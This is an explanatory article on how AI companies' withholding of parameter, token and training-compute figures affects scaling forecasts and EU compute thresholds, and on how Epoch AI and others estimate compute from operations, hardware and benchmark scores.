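# Undisclosed model scale and its effects on AI forecasting and compute-threshold laws

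## What is model scale, and how is it counted?

The scale of an AI model refers to three quantities: how many adjustable numbers the model contains, how much data its developer trained it on, and how much computation the training took. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, greater scale has gone with better performance for years. Forecasters therefore use scale to project how fast AI will improve, and the European Union uses the amount of computation to decide which models are subject to extra legal requirements. The leading AI companies no longer publish these figures for their main models, so forecasters and regulators work largely from estimates.

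### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The model computes its probabilities from the input using its parameters, which are numbers set during training.

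A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or one addition. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. FLOP/s looks similar but measures a chip's speed in operations per second.

Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour. It includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely.

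In a dense model, every parameter is used to process every token. Many recent models instead use a mixture of experts, which *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes as dividing large parts of the network into blocks called experts and sending each token through only a few of them. Such a model has two parameter counts. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count, which covers only the parameters used for a given token, determines how much arithmetic it does per token. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes both. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 1.6 trillion and 49 billion for its larger model, V4-Pro. From V3 to V4-Pro, the total more than doubled, but the arithmetic per token rose by only about a third.

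### The rule of six

Anyone who knows the active parameters and the number of training tokens can work out the training compute to a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter when a model trains on one token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction by multiplying an incoming number by the parameter and adding the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Training then compares the prediction with the actual next token and works back through the network to find how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight coding model, explains that the computer must calculate how the error depends on both the parameters and each layer's inputs. It needs the second result to pass the correction to the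 layer before. Each calculation takes another multiplication and addition per parameter, so the backward pass adds four operations, for a total of six.

For a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which people in the field usually write as 6e24. For V4-Pro, which DeepSeek pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, it gives about 9.7e24. Mistakenly using V4-Pro's total parameters instead of its active ones would give 3.2e26, about 33 times too much.

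The rule leaves out some of the computation, mainly attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention requires more computation per token as the text gets longer. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, compared the rule with a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model whose details Meta published. The rule gave 3.8e25 FLOP and the detailed calculation gave 4.06e25, a difference of about 6 percent. The gap would widen if developers began training mainly on very long texts, of 100,000 tokens or more.

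Units can also cause errors, because some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of more than 3,700 AI models, counts each of these combined operations as two FLOP, according to its methods guide, *Estimation*.

### What a scaling law says

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that links a model's scale to its loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts text. The loss is lower when the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss followed a power law, meaning that multiplying the scale by a given factor always lowered the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by 5 percent when data was plentiful. When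 compute was divided well between model size and data, the loss was proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11 percent. The network's depth and width mattered far less than its total size.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a successor, which *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) restates. It divides the loss into three parts:

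L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for limited model size and limited data, and the remaining letters are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. Training compute is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can solve for the model size and amount of data that give the lowest loss.

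These formulas let a forecaster fit a curve to small training runs and predict the loss of another run before anyone paid for it. Lawmakers had other reasons to like the measure. A developer largely settles its training compute before training starts, an auditor can check it afterwards, and it can be compared between companies. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, acknowledges these advantages while criticising the measure. The weak point is inferring ability from loss. The Joint Research Centre found that compute is some guide to a model's average over many tests but a poor guide to any single skill. Even so, in November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page still reported that more compute, power and data had consistently led to better performance.

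### Which compute belongs to a model?

The rule of six gives the compute used in one training stage. Developing a finished model usually involves several stages, along with experiments and other models, and people who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about which of these to include in the total.

Post-training used to be too small to affect the compute count much. It took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3, less than 0.2 percent. Then developers began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, this training used about a fifth as much compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model of this kind, as the pretraining of its base model. Adding the same proportion to the 6e24 in the example above would give 7.2e24.

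An addition of that size can matter in law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" above 1e25 FLOP, and V4-Pro's pretraining, at 9.7e24, falls about 3 percent short. That gap is smaller than the rule's error, and a post-training stage one-twentieth the size of pretraining would put the total over the threshold. Fine-tuning probably counts in the EU, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), whereas the former American executive order on AI left the matter open.

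Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) for leaving post-training out of the count, mainly because scaling laws describe the effect of pretraining compute. Nobody had evidence for what a combined total would predict. They were right about the laws, but as post-training grows, their approach omits more of what makes a model capable. Simply adding the two kinds of compute is also a problem, because an operation of reasoning training can improve a model much more than an operation of pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and its reasoning model o1 scored 77 percent. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, but cautions that OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o. Part of the gain also came from running o1 for longer on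 each question.

Failed runs and experiments account for much more compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, over slightly later periods, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to perform fewer operations per chip-hour, so the gap in FLOP is probably narrower. The counting rules in the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, exclude discarded versions because nothing from them goes directly into the final model. The Joint Research Centre also excludes them. That seems reasonable for a regulator who wants to know what one model can do, but a forecaster estimating the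 cost of the next advance needs to include failed runs and experiments.

Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, also takes compute to produce. Epoch AI estimates that producing it for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, took about 25 percent as much compute as the pretraining compute budget. Epoch leaves such compute out of its own totals, while the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the things to count. The Joint Research Centre would prefer to exclude text that any developer could train on, because it resembles a purchased dataset, and to include data whose value depends on the state of the model in training. Its example of the latter is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4e13 FLOP and learning from the move took only 1e11, so a count of the learning alone would have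 missed nearly all the compute.

Reinforcement learning for language models follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The model generates many attempts before it is trained on them, and each generated token takes two operations per active parameter. Applying the rule of six to the tokens the model trains on leaves out the operations used to generate the attempts.

Distillation raises a similar problem. A developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", usually a larger model, and the student performs better than its own training compute would suggest. One could count only the student's training compute, add the compute used to run the teacher, or add the teacher's training compute as well. The Joint Research Centre would add only the compute used to run the teacher, provided the teacher has finished its own training. The European Commission's guidelines go further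 and count the compute of the original model, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

In its latest method, DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist from the base model for each field, such as mathematics or coding. It then distils all the specialists into the single model it releases. If the specialists count as ordinary teachers, whose training is excluded, the total leaves out most of the training that produced the final model's skills.

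A developer can also start from another company's model. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from that base. In the same proportions, a developer starting from the 6e24 example would use 1.8e25 itself, for a total of 2.4e25. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in the total in such cases.

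Compute is harder to count when a developer combines several models. The Joint Research Centre gives the example of a developer joining ten models of 1e25 FLOP each into one mixture of experts. It would count only the largest model's compute, 1e25 FLOP, and concedes that developers could exploit this to hide compute. The Frontier Model Forum treats models that are combined and then trained further as one model "with all the resulting computation", which most naturally means the sum, 1e26 FLOP in this example.

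### Does an 8-bit operation equal a 16-bit one?

Chips store each number in a fixed count of bits, and using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less precise. For a long time, developers trained models mainly with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek-V3 did much of its training in 8-bit, and V4 stores the parameters of its experts in 4-bit. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) assumes in its main analysis that the same chips can perform about 1.8 times as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one.

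Epoch AI and the Frontier Model Forum count every operation as one, whatever its precision. The Joint Research Centre broadly agrees, reasoning that a 32-bit model does only marginally better than a 16-bit model with the same FLOP. That comparison is weak evidence about 8-bit or 4-bit models, where rounding is much coarser. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that low precision makes a model behave as if it had fewer parameters. In their formula, a model with N parameters trained at P bits performs like one with N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³ parameters, where γ is a fitted constant. The factor is close to 1 when P is large and shrinks as P falls. They checked the formula only on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models. The 2026 work on mixed precision found that the best precision rises with the compute budget, which suggests that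 the penalty for very low precision does not fade as models grow.

Counting operations equally at every precision therefore probably gives too much credit to models trained at low precision, though nobody has measured how much at full scale. The advantage is that an outsider who knows the parameter and token counts can estimate compute without knowing the number format. Someone who estimates compute from the chips and the training time does need to know the format, because a wrong guess between 8 and 16 bits changes the estimate by a factor of about two.

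## What do AI companies withhold about scale, and why?

In 2020 anyone could calculate the training compute of OpenAI's best language model from the paper that introduced it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the rule of six, its training compute was about 3.15e23 FLOP. The paper also gave the type of chip, and the number of layers and the learning rate for GPT-3 and seven smaller versions. A table listed the size of each source of training data and its share of the mix. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60 percent.

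The paper disclosed less about what the data contained. It described Books1 and Books2, two sources that together held 67 billion tokens, only as internet-based collections of books.

Other developers published similar figures. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists parameters, training tokens and training FLOP for GPT-3 and four model families from Google and DeepMind. DeepMind's Chinchilla used about as much compute as the company's earlier Gopher (5.63e23 FLOP against 5.46e23), but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on about four times as much text. The largest model in the paper, Google's PaLM, had 540 billion parameters and used 2.5e24 FLOP, roughly eight times as much as GPT-3.

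### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI stopped publishing figures on model scale in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers the model's exam results at length but says little about how it was built beyond its general design, its mix of public and licensed training data, and its fine-tuning on human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the training compute and the construction of the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It said it planned to share technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

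The same report describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a scaling law to smaller models, none of which used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The chart of this result shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can compare the models but can't tell how much compute any of them used.

In May 2024, *OpenAI* (2024), a record of the company's disclosures by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), still listed the size of GPT-4's training data as not disclosed and quoted the sentence from 2023 as the explanation.

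### What each company publishes

The most systematic comparison of companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it has published enough information about its flagship model as of May 2025.

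The requirements on scale are modest. A developer can earn the compute point by giving an estimate to one significant figure and describing its method. The example answer uses the counting guidance of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon, so those companies would have little basis for objecting that there is no agreed way to count. The table shows which developers earned the relevant points.

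| Company and model | Model size | Data size | Compute of final training run | Compute indicators met (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | No | No | No | 1 |
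| Google, Gemini 2.5 | No | No | No | 1 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No | No | No | 1 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | No | No | No | 0 |
| OpenAI, o3 | No | No | No | 0 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | No | No | No | 0 |
| Midjourney, V7 | No | No | No | 0 |

The size column needs to be read with care because the indicator behind it also covers other basic properties, such as the model's architecture. The column's entries follow from the totals that Wan and colleagues give for the group of indicators that includes this one.

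Five of the six companies with a "yes" for size release open-weight models. They cannot keep the size secret, because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. The download does not show how much text or compute went into training, and AI21 Labs gives neither figure. Open-weight developers disclose even less about what the text was. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

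Some companies marked "no" for compute still publish enough for outsiders to estimate it. DeepSeek never stated a FLOP total for its reasoning model, R1, but Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that the company published the 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.8 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3, the model from which it built R1. With V3's 37 billion active parameters, the rule of six gives about 3.3e24 FLOP for pretraining. Outsiders can make the same estimate for Meta's and Alibaba's models, since both companies publish model size and the amount of training data.

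DeepSeek's figures also suggest that an estimate by Epoch AI was too high. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 chip-hours, which is under 4 percent of the chip-hours used to pretrain V3. Epoch AI estimated that this training used about a fifth as much compute as the pretraining. For both figures to be right, the chips would have had to do about five times as many operations per hour when training R1-Zero as they did in pretraining, which is unlikely.

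Outsiders cannot do such calculations for OpenAI. In the answers it prepared for Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, it wrote "Not disclosed" for o3's data size, training compute, hardware, training time and even the owner of the computers. Anthropic also scored zero on compute and on the size and make-up of its data. Google, Amazon and xAI each earned their single compute point by disclosing that they train on their own machines, which doesn't tell outsiders how much compute they used. Meta earned a second point by publishing an estimate of 1,999 tons of carbon emissions from training Llama 4.

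For eight of the 13 companies, outsiders can neither look up the training compute nor calculate it from published figures. These figures would matter most for the models trained with the most compute, but Wan and colleagues point out that the models that probably used the most, according to Epoch AI's estimates, come from the least open developers.

### Has disclosure declined?

The average score on the Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but much of the drop may come from changes in the Index itself rather than a decline in openness. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers added 55 and revised the other 36, often to make them stricter.

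The set of companies scored also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, lists four companies new to the Index: DeepSeek with 32 points, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, and the fall would be nine points instead of 17.

Companies were also less willing to take part. In 2024, 74 percent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, and many used it to publish things they had not disclosed before. In 2025 only 30 percent agreed, and the researchers had to gather information on six of the 13 companies from public documents. Of the companies that declined, one said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this kind of openness was unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses. The three highest scorers, IBM,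 Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had used 6e23 FLOP to train its model, but in 2025 it gave no figure for the successor. Among companies in both editions, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while IBM and Writer gained. However, the average score is a poor guide to the trend in disclosure of scale, because it combines three or four indicators about scale with more than 90 on topics such as usage policies and whistleblower protection. OpenAI had withheld its scale figures since 2023, so it had little left to withdraw.

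More recent counts cover only compute. In December 2026, the data site Our World in Data published a chart of the training compute of notable AI models since 1950, using Epoch AI's data. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reported that about half of the models were missing from the chart because researchers could not make even a rough estimate of their compute. In a separate timeline of leading models, none had a compute figure reported by its maker, and almost all of those from the past year also lacked the estimates that were supposed to replace official figures.

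The accompanying article, *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler 2026, written with Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina), compares this record with recent statements by the companies' leaders. In September 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that the company wanted to be "extremely transparent", and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that "the public deserves to know what is going on". The article argues that disclosing training compute would be an easy first step, since the companies already have the numbers. Ritchie adds that they need them for reports to regulators.

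### How far do the reasons go?

In 2023, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details. Wan and colleagues suggest copyright lawsuits as another reason, and mention that Anthropic and Google have cited security when declining to disclose some things. These reasons apply very unevenly to parameters, data and compute.

Copyright is a reason to withhold data sources. Authors and publishers have sued several developers for training on their work, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A published list of sources could give future plaintiffs evidence. A token count is much less risky because it does not identify any book or website. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba seem to make this distinction, since each publishes how much data it used but not the mix of languages or subjects. A FLOP total reveals even less about the sources, and a parameter count reveals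 nothing about them. At most, a developer might worry that someone with both figures could divide the FLOP total by the parameter count to estimate roughly how many tokens it used.

The security argument is mainly about theft. Someone who copied a model's parameters could run it without the developer's permission or safeguards. The parameter count would tell a thief how large the file is, about a terabyte for a trillion parameters stored in 8 bits each, but it would not help them gain access to the file, and neither would a token count or a FLOP total. Details of the hardware and its location might be more useful to an attacker. Anthropic and Google both publish enough about their defences against theft to earn the Index's point for it, and a description of those defences seems more sensitive than a rounded count of operations.

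OpenAI did not explain what it meant by safety implications. It probably meant that details of GPT-4 would help others build equally powerful models, perhaps with less care. This is a better reason to withhold the architecture and training method, which OpenAI also withheld, than to withhold the scale. The scale would still help an imitator somewhat. The parameter and token counts would give them a combination that works, and the total FLOP would indicate roughly how many chips a government or company would need before it was worth trying.

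It is hard to tell how much this secrecy has delayed competitors. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones in the length of the tasks they could complete. The gap might have been shorter if the leading companies had published everything. But by then DeepSeek and others were publishing the size and data of models not far behind the best, so an imitator could get a workable recipe without any disclosure from OpenAI.

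Safety is also a reason to disclose. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI wrote that predicting future models' capabilities is important for safety, and that it hoped registering such predictions before training would become a common goal. Outsiders need compute figures to make or check these predictions, but the report's chart shows compute only relative to GPT-4's.

Competition is the only one of these reasons that plausibly explains why companies withhold all three quantities. A rival that knew the number of active parameters could estimate the cost of running the model and compare it with the price. The parameter and token counts together show how a developer divided its compute between model size and training data. Competitors could see from the figures for Gopher and Chinchilla how DeepMind had changed that division, and could copy it without paying for the experiments that led to it.

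A FLOP total reveals less. A total of 6e24 fits both a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens and one with 200 billion trained on 5 trillion. It does show whether a better model came from more compute or from better methods. Bachler and his co-authors want the public to know this because compute depends on chips and power stations that take years to build, while better methods could spread much faster. Rivals would like to know it too, since a large improvement with little extra compute means there is a method worth looking for. Rounding the total to one significant figure would barely hide where the improvement came from.

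So companies do have something to lose by disclosing scale, but some disclose it anyway. IBM and Writer publish everything in the table and still compete for customers. Their models are small, though, so they are not closely comparable to OpenAI or Google. IBM puts the total cost of Granite 3 8B at $10 million, including only $2 million for the final pretraining run. IBM and Writer also sell to businesses, which may bear some of the risk if a model goes wrong and so have reason to ask how it was made. DeepSeek is a better comparison because its models are much larger and it publishes the size and token count of each. But a company that is catching up has fewer secrets to protect than one in the lead.

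The figures also lose competitive value as a model ages, and rivals can learn little of use from the compute total of a model that its maker has already replaced. Competition can therefore justify withholding the figures for some months more easily than withholding them permanently. OpenAI was still withholding the size of GPT-4's training data 14 months after releasing the model.

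## How do outsiders estimate training compute?

Most published estimates of training compute for models whose makers disclose nothing come from Epoch AI. Epoch AI records the developer's own figure if there is one. Otherwise, it estimates the compute by counting operations from the model's size and data, calculating it from the chips used and the training time, or inferring it from benchmark scores.

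### Counting operations

Epoch AI counts operations whenever it has the figures, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about what fraction of their peak speed the chips reached. For a language model, it uses the rule of six, which multiplies active parameters by training tokens by six. Meta gave both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024): 405 billion parameters, all active, and 15.6 trillion tokens.

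6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's own total is also 3.8e25. The match is weak evidence that the figure is accurate, since Meta probably used the same rule.

If a developer describes a model's architecture but leaves out the parameter count, an outsider can calculate it by adding up the parameters in each layer. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers. From the dimensions in Meta's paper, each layer has about 0.57 billion parameters for attention and 2.62 billion in the feed-forward block, so the layers hold 401.6 billion. The tables that turn tokens into numbers and back add 4.2 billion, for a total of 405.8 billion.

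Developers who keep a model's scale secret withhold its parameter count, architecture and token count together. Outsiders can get some idea of the model's size from its price and speed, but not of how much text it was trained on. If they have a rough size, they can estimate the token count by assuming that the developer used scaling laws to split its compute between parameters and data. This would have worked well for Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta stayed close to the 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens (about 41 tokens per parameter) that its scaling laws predicted would be optimal.

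The assumption fails badly for the smallest model in the same family. At 41 tokens per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 0.33 trillion tokens. Meta used about 15 trillion, so an estimate made this way would be about 45 times too low. Meta deliberately trained its small models far past the recommended point because extra training improves a model's performance without making it more expensive to run. Any company that serves millions of users has the same incentive.

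### Multiplying up from the chips

The hardware method needs no information about the model itself:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on NVIDIA H100 chips. The model card gives 30.84 million chip-hours, or 1.11e11 chip-seconds. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format that Meta used. At that speed, the chips would have performed 1.10e26 operations. Meta's paper reports 41 percent utilization for the main configuration of 16,384 chips, which lowers the estimate to 4.5e25 operations, about 19 percent above the count.

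Downtime probably explains much of the difference. Meta measured utilization while training was running, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* records 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and gives the share of time spent on useful training only as "higher than 90%". If the chip-hours include downtime, a share of exactly 90 percent would lower the estimate to 4.05e25. This nearly matches the Joint Research Centre's detailed calculation of 4.06e25, though partly by luck, since the true share was somewhat higher. Meta also trained the model on about 800 billion tokens of very long text, which add at least 5 percent to the count if they are not already part of the 15.6 trillion.

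So two methods with almost no inputs in common agree to within about a fifth when the developer publishes everything. The agreement loosens as the inputs disappear:

- Without the utilization, an outsider would use Epoch AI's typical range for large runs, 30 to 50 percent, and get 3.3e25 to 5.5e25.
- Without the chip-hours, but knowing that Meta used about 16,000 chips for two to four months, the same outsider would get 2.5e25 to 8.4e25.
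- Without the number format, the upper end would double, because the H100's peak speed in 8-bit is twice as high.

Epoch AI fills such gaps from context. It infers the type of chip from the company and the year. For a Google model, for example, it assumes the generation of Google's own chips that was current at the time. It bases utilization on similar models from the same period. For ImageGPT, an image model OpenAI announced in 2020, the only hardware figure was "roughly 2500 V100-days" (the V100 is an older NVIDIA chip). Epoch AI assumed 30 percent utilization and 16-bit numbers, reasoning that a large company would have used 16-bit numbers by then, and arrived at an estimate of 8.1e21 FLOP.

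DeepSeek-V3 shows how these assumptions can go wrong. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and did much of the computation in 8-bit precision. Multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours by the 8-bit peak speed that Denain and Wu use for the H800 and a utilization of 40 percent gives 6.1e24 FLOP. The rule of six gives 3.3e24, which implies a utilization of 22 percent. Denain and Wu allow for such low utilization by assuming 15 to 35 percent when they estimate the costs of Chinese companies.

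They assume much lower chip utilization for reinforcement learning, because the model spends most of that stage generating text, which uses the chips less efficiently than training does. The main text of their article gives 5 to 20 percent, and the appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. The ranges overlap only between 5 and 10 percent, so outsiders have little idea how much compute a given number of chip-hours represents in reinforcement learning, which is a growing part of training.

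Companies that publish no technical details sometimes disclose training costs or hardware, which outsiders can use to estimate compute. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP. For example, at $2 per chip-hour, $30 million rents 15 million H100-hours, which at 40 percent utilization gives 2.1e25 FLOP. For xAI's Grok 3, Epoch AI used statements by the company and its founder, Elon Musk, about the hardware and training time. It estimated 4.6e26 FLOP and graded the estimate "high-precision", although xAI scored no better than OpenAI on disclosing the scale of its models.

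OpenAI said less about GPT-4.5, so Epoch AI had to estimate both the number of chips and the training time. It assumed that the model was trained at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images and another firm's estimate, and the training time at 90 to 165 days. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2e26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.6e26.

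### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

A company that says nothing about training still publishes its model's test scores, and outsiders can run more tests themselves. Epoch AI imputes compute from these scores, meaning that it fills in the unknown value from known ones. It starts with models whose compute is known and plots their scores on a benchmark against the logarithm of their compute. It then fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near a perfect score. In its simplest form the curve is:

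score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log C − m)))

Here C is training compute, m is the point at which a model scores 50 percent, and k sets the steepness. To estimate an unknown model's compute, Epoch AI finds the model's score on the curve and reads off C. It repeats this for every benchmark on which the model has a score and takes the median estimate.

Meta used a similar curve in the opposite direction, to predict scores from compute. It forecast Llama 3.1 405B's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, using training runs of up to 1e22 FLOP and the scores of its older Llama 2 models. The forecast was only slightly too low, even though the final run was almost 4,000 times larger than the largest experiment. But Meta knew its own data and methods, whereas Epoch AI has to apply one curve to models from different companies. It must therefore assume that each model gained about as much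 per operation as the reference models did. If a developer's methods were better than those behind the reference models, the estimate will be too high.

To limit this error, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It then tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest.

| Left out of the fit | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth |
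|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 0.7 |
| All Llama 3 models: 8B | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 0.5 |
| All Llama 3 models: 70B | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 |
| All Llama 3 models: 405B | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 |

Across all the tests, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0. They depended a lot on the choice of reference models. The estimate for Llama 3 405B was 2.6e25 FLOP when the fit included smaller models from the same family and 4.6e25 FLOP when it didn't.

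The test can only include models whose compute is known, which mostly come from developers that publish openly. Errors could be larger for secretive companies, and the estimates for GPT-4.5 suggest that they sometimes are. Imputation gave 6.4e25 FLOP, while the hardware assumptions above imply two to nine times as much. OpenAI may have got unusually little improvement from the extra compute, in which case the imputed figure is an estimate of what a typical model would have needed to reach the same scores. Or the training run may have used fewer chips or less time than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI considered its evidence on the cluster and duration stronger than its evidence on FLOP, and used the hardware figures to estimate what the model cost.

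Another problem is that the curve flattens near the top, so a small difference in score there corresponds to a large difference in compute. On the simple curve above, one percentage point moves the logarithm of the estimate about five times as far at a score of 95 percent as at 50 percent. A benchmark stops being useful for estimating compute as models get close to perfect scores, and researchers then need harder benchmarks on which enough models of known compute have also been tested.

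Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models perform better partly because they use more compute when answering, so the curve would overestimate their training compute. Epoch AI also declined to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models and had probably benefited from better techniques. Most leading models released since then reason before they answer, so the method, built to estimate compute for the most secretive developers' models, no longer works on their main products. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes in a footnote that data on closed models is limited after early 2025.

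Without more direct evidence, outsiders have to judge what the developer had the resources to build and would have wanted to build. Epoch AI gave no figure for GPT-4.1, but listed it as above 1e25 FLOP because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. It estimated 1.5e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, reasoning that Anthropic had almost certainly trained it at a larger scale than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and perhaps at a similar scale to GPT-4.5 or Grok 3.

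Some estimates also depend on other estimates. The start-up Inflection AI said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 percent of the compute used for GPT-4, which is 8.4e24 FLOP if Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right. But Inflection had reported 1.0e25 FLOP for the model's predecessor, which performed worse, so Epoch AI raised its estimate for Inflection-2.5 to 1.0e25 FLOP.

### How uncertain are the estimates?

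Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence grades. Each grade stands for a 90 percent interval, so about one true value in ten should fall outside it. The last column shows each interval for an estimate of 1e26 FLOP.

| Grade | Error in either direction | Typical basis | Interval around 1e26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3-fold | Reported figures, or only utilization assumed | 3.3e25 to 3e26 |
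| Likely | 10-fold | Further details missing, such as the number format | 1e25 to 1e27 |
| Speculative | About 31-fold | Plausible ranges for training time and hardware | 3.2e24 to 3.1e27 |

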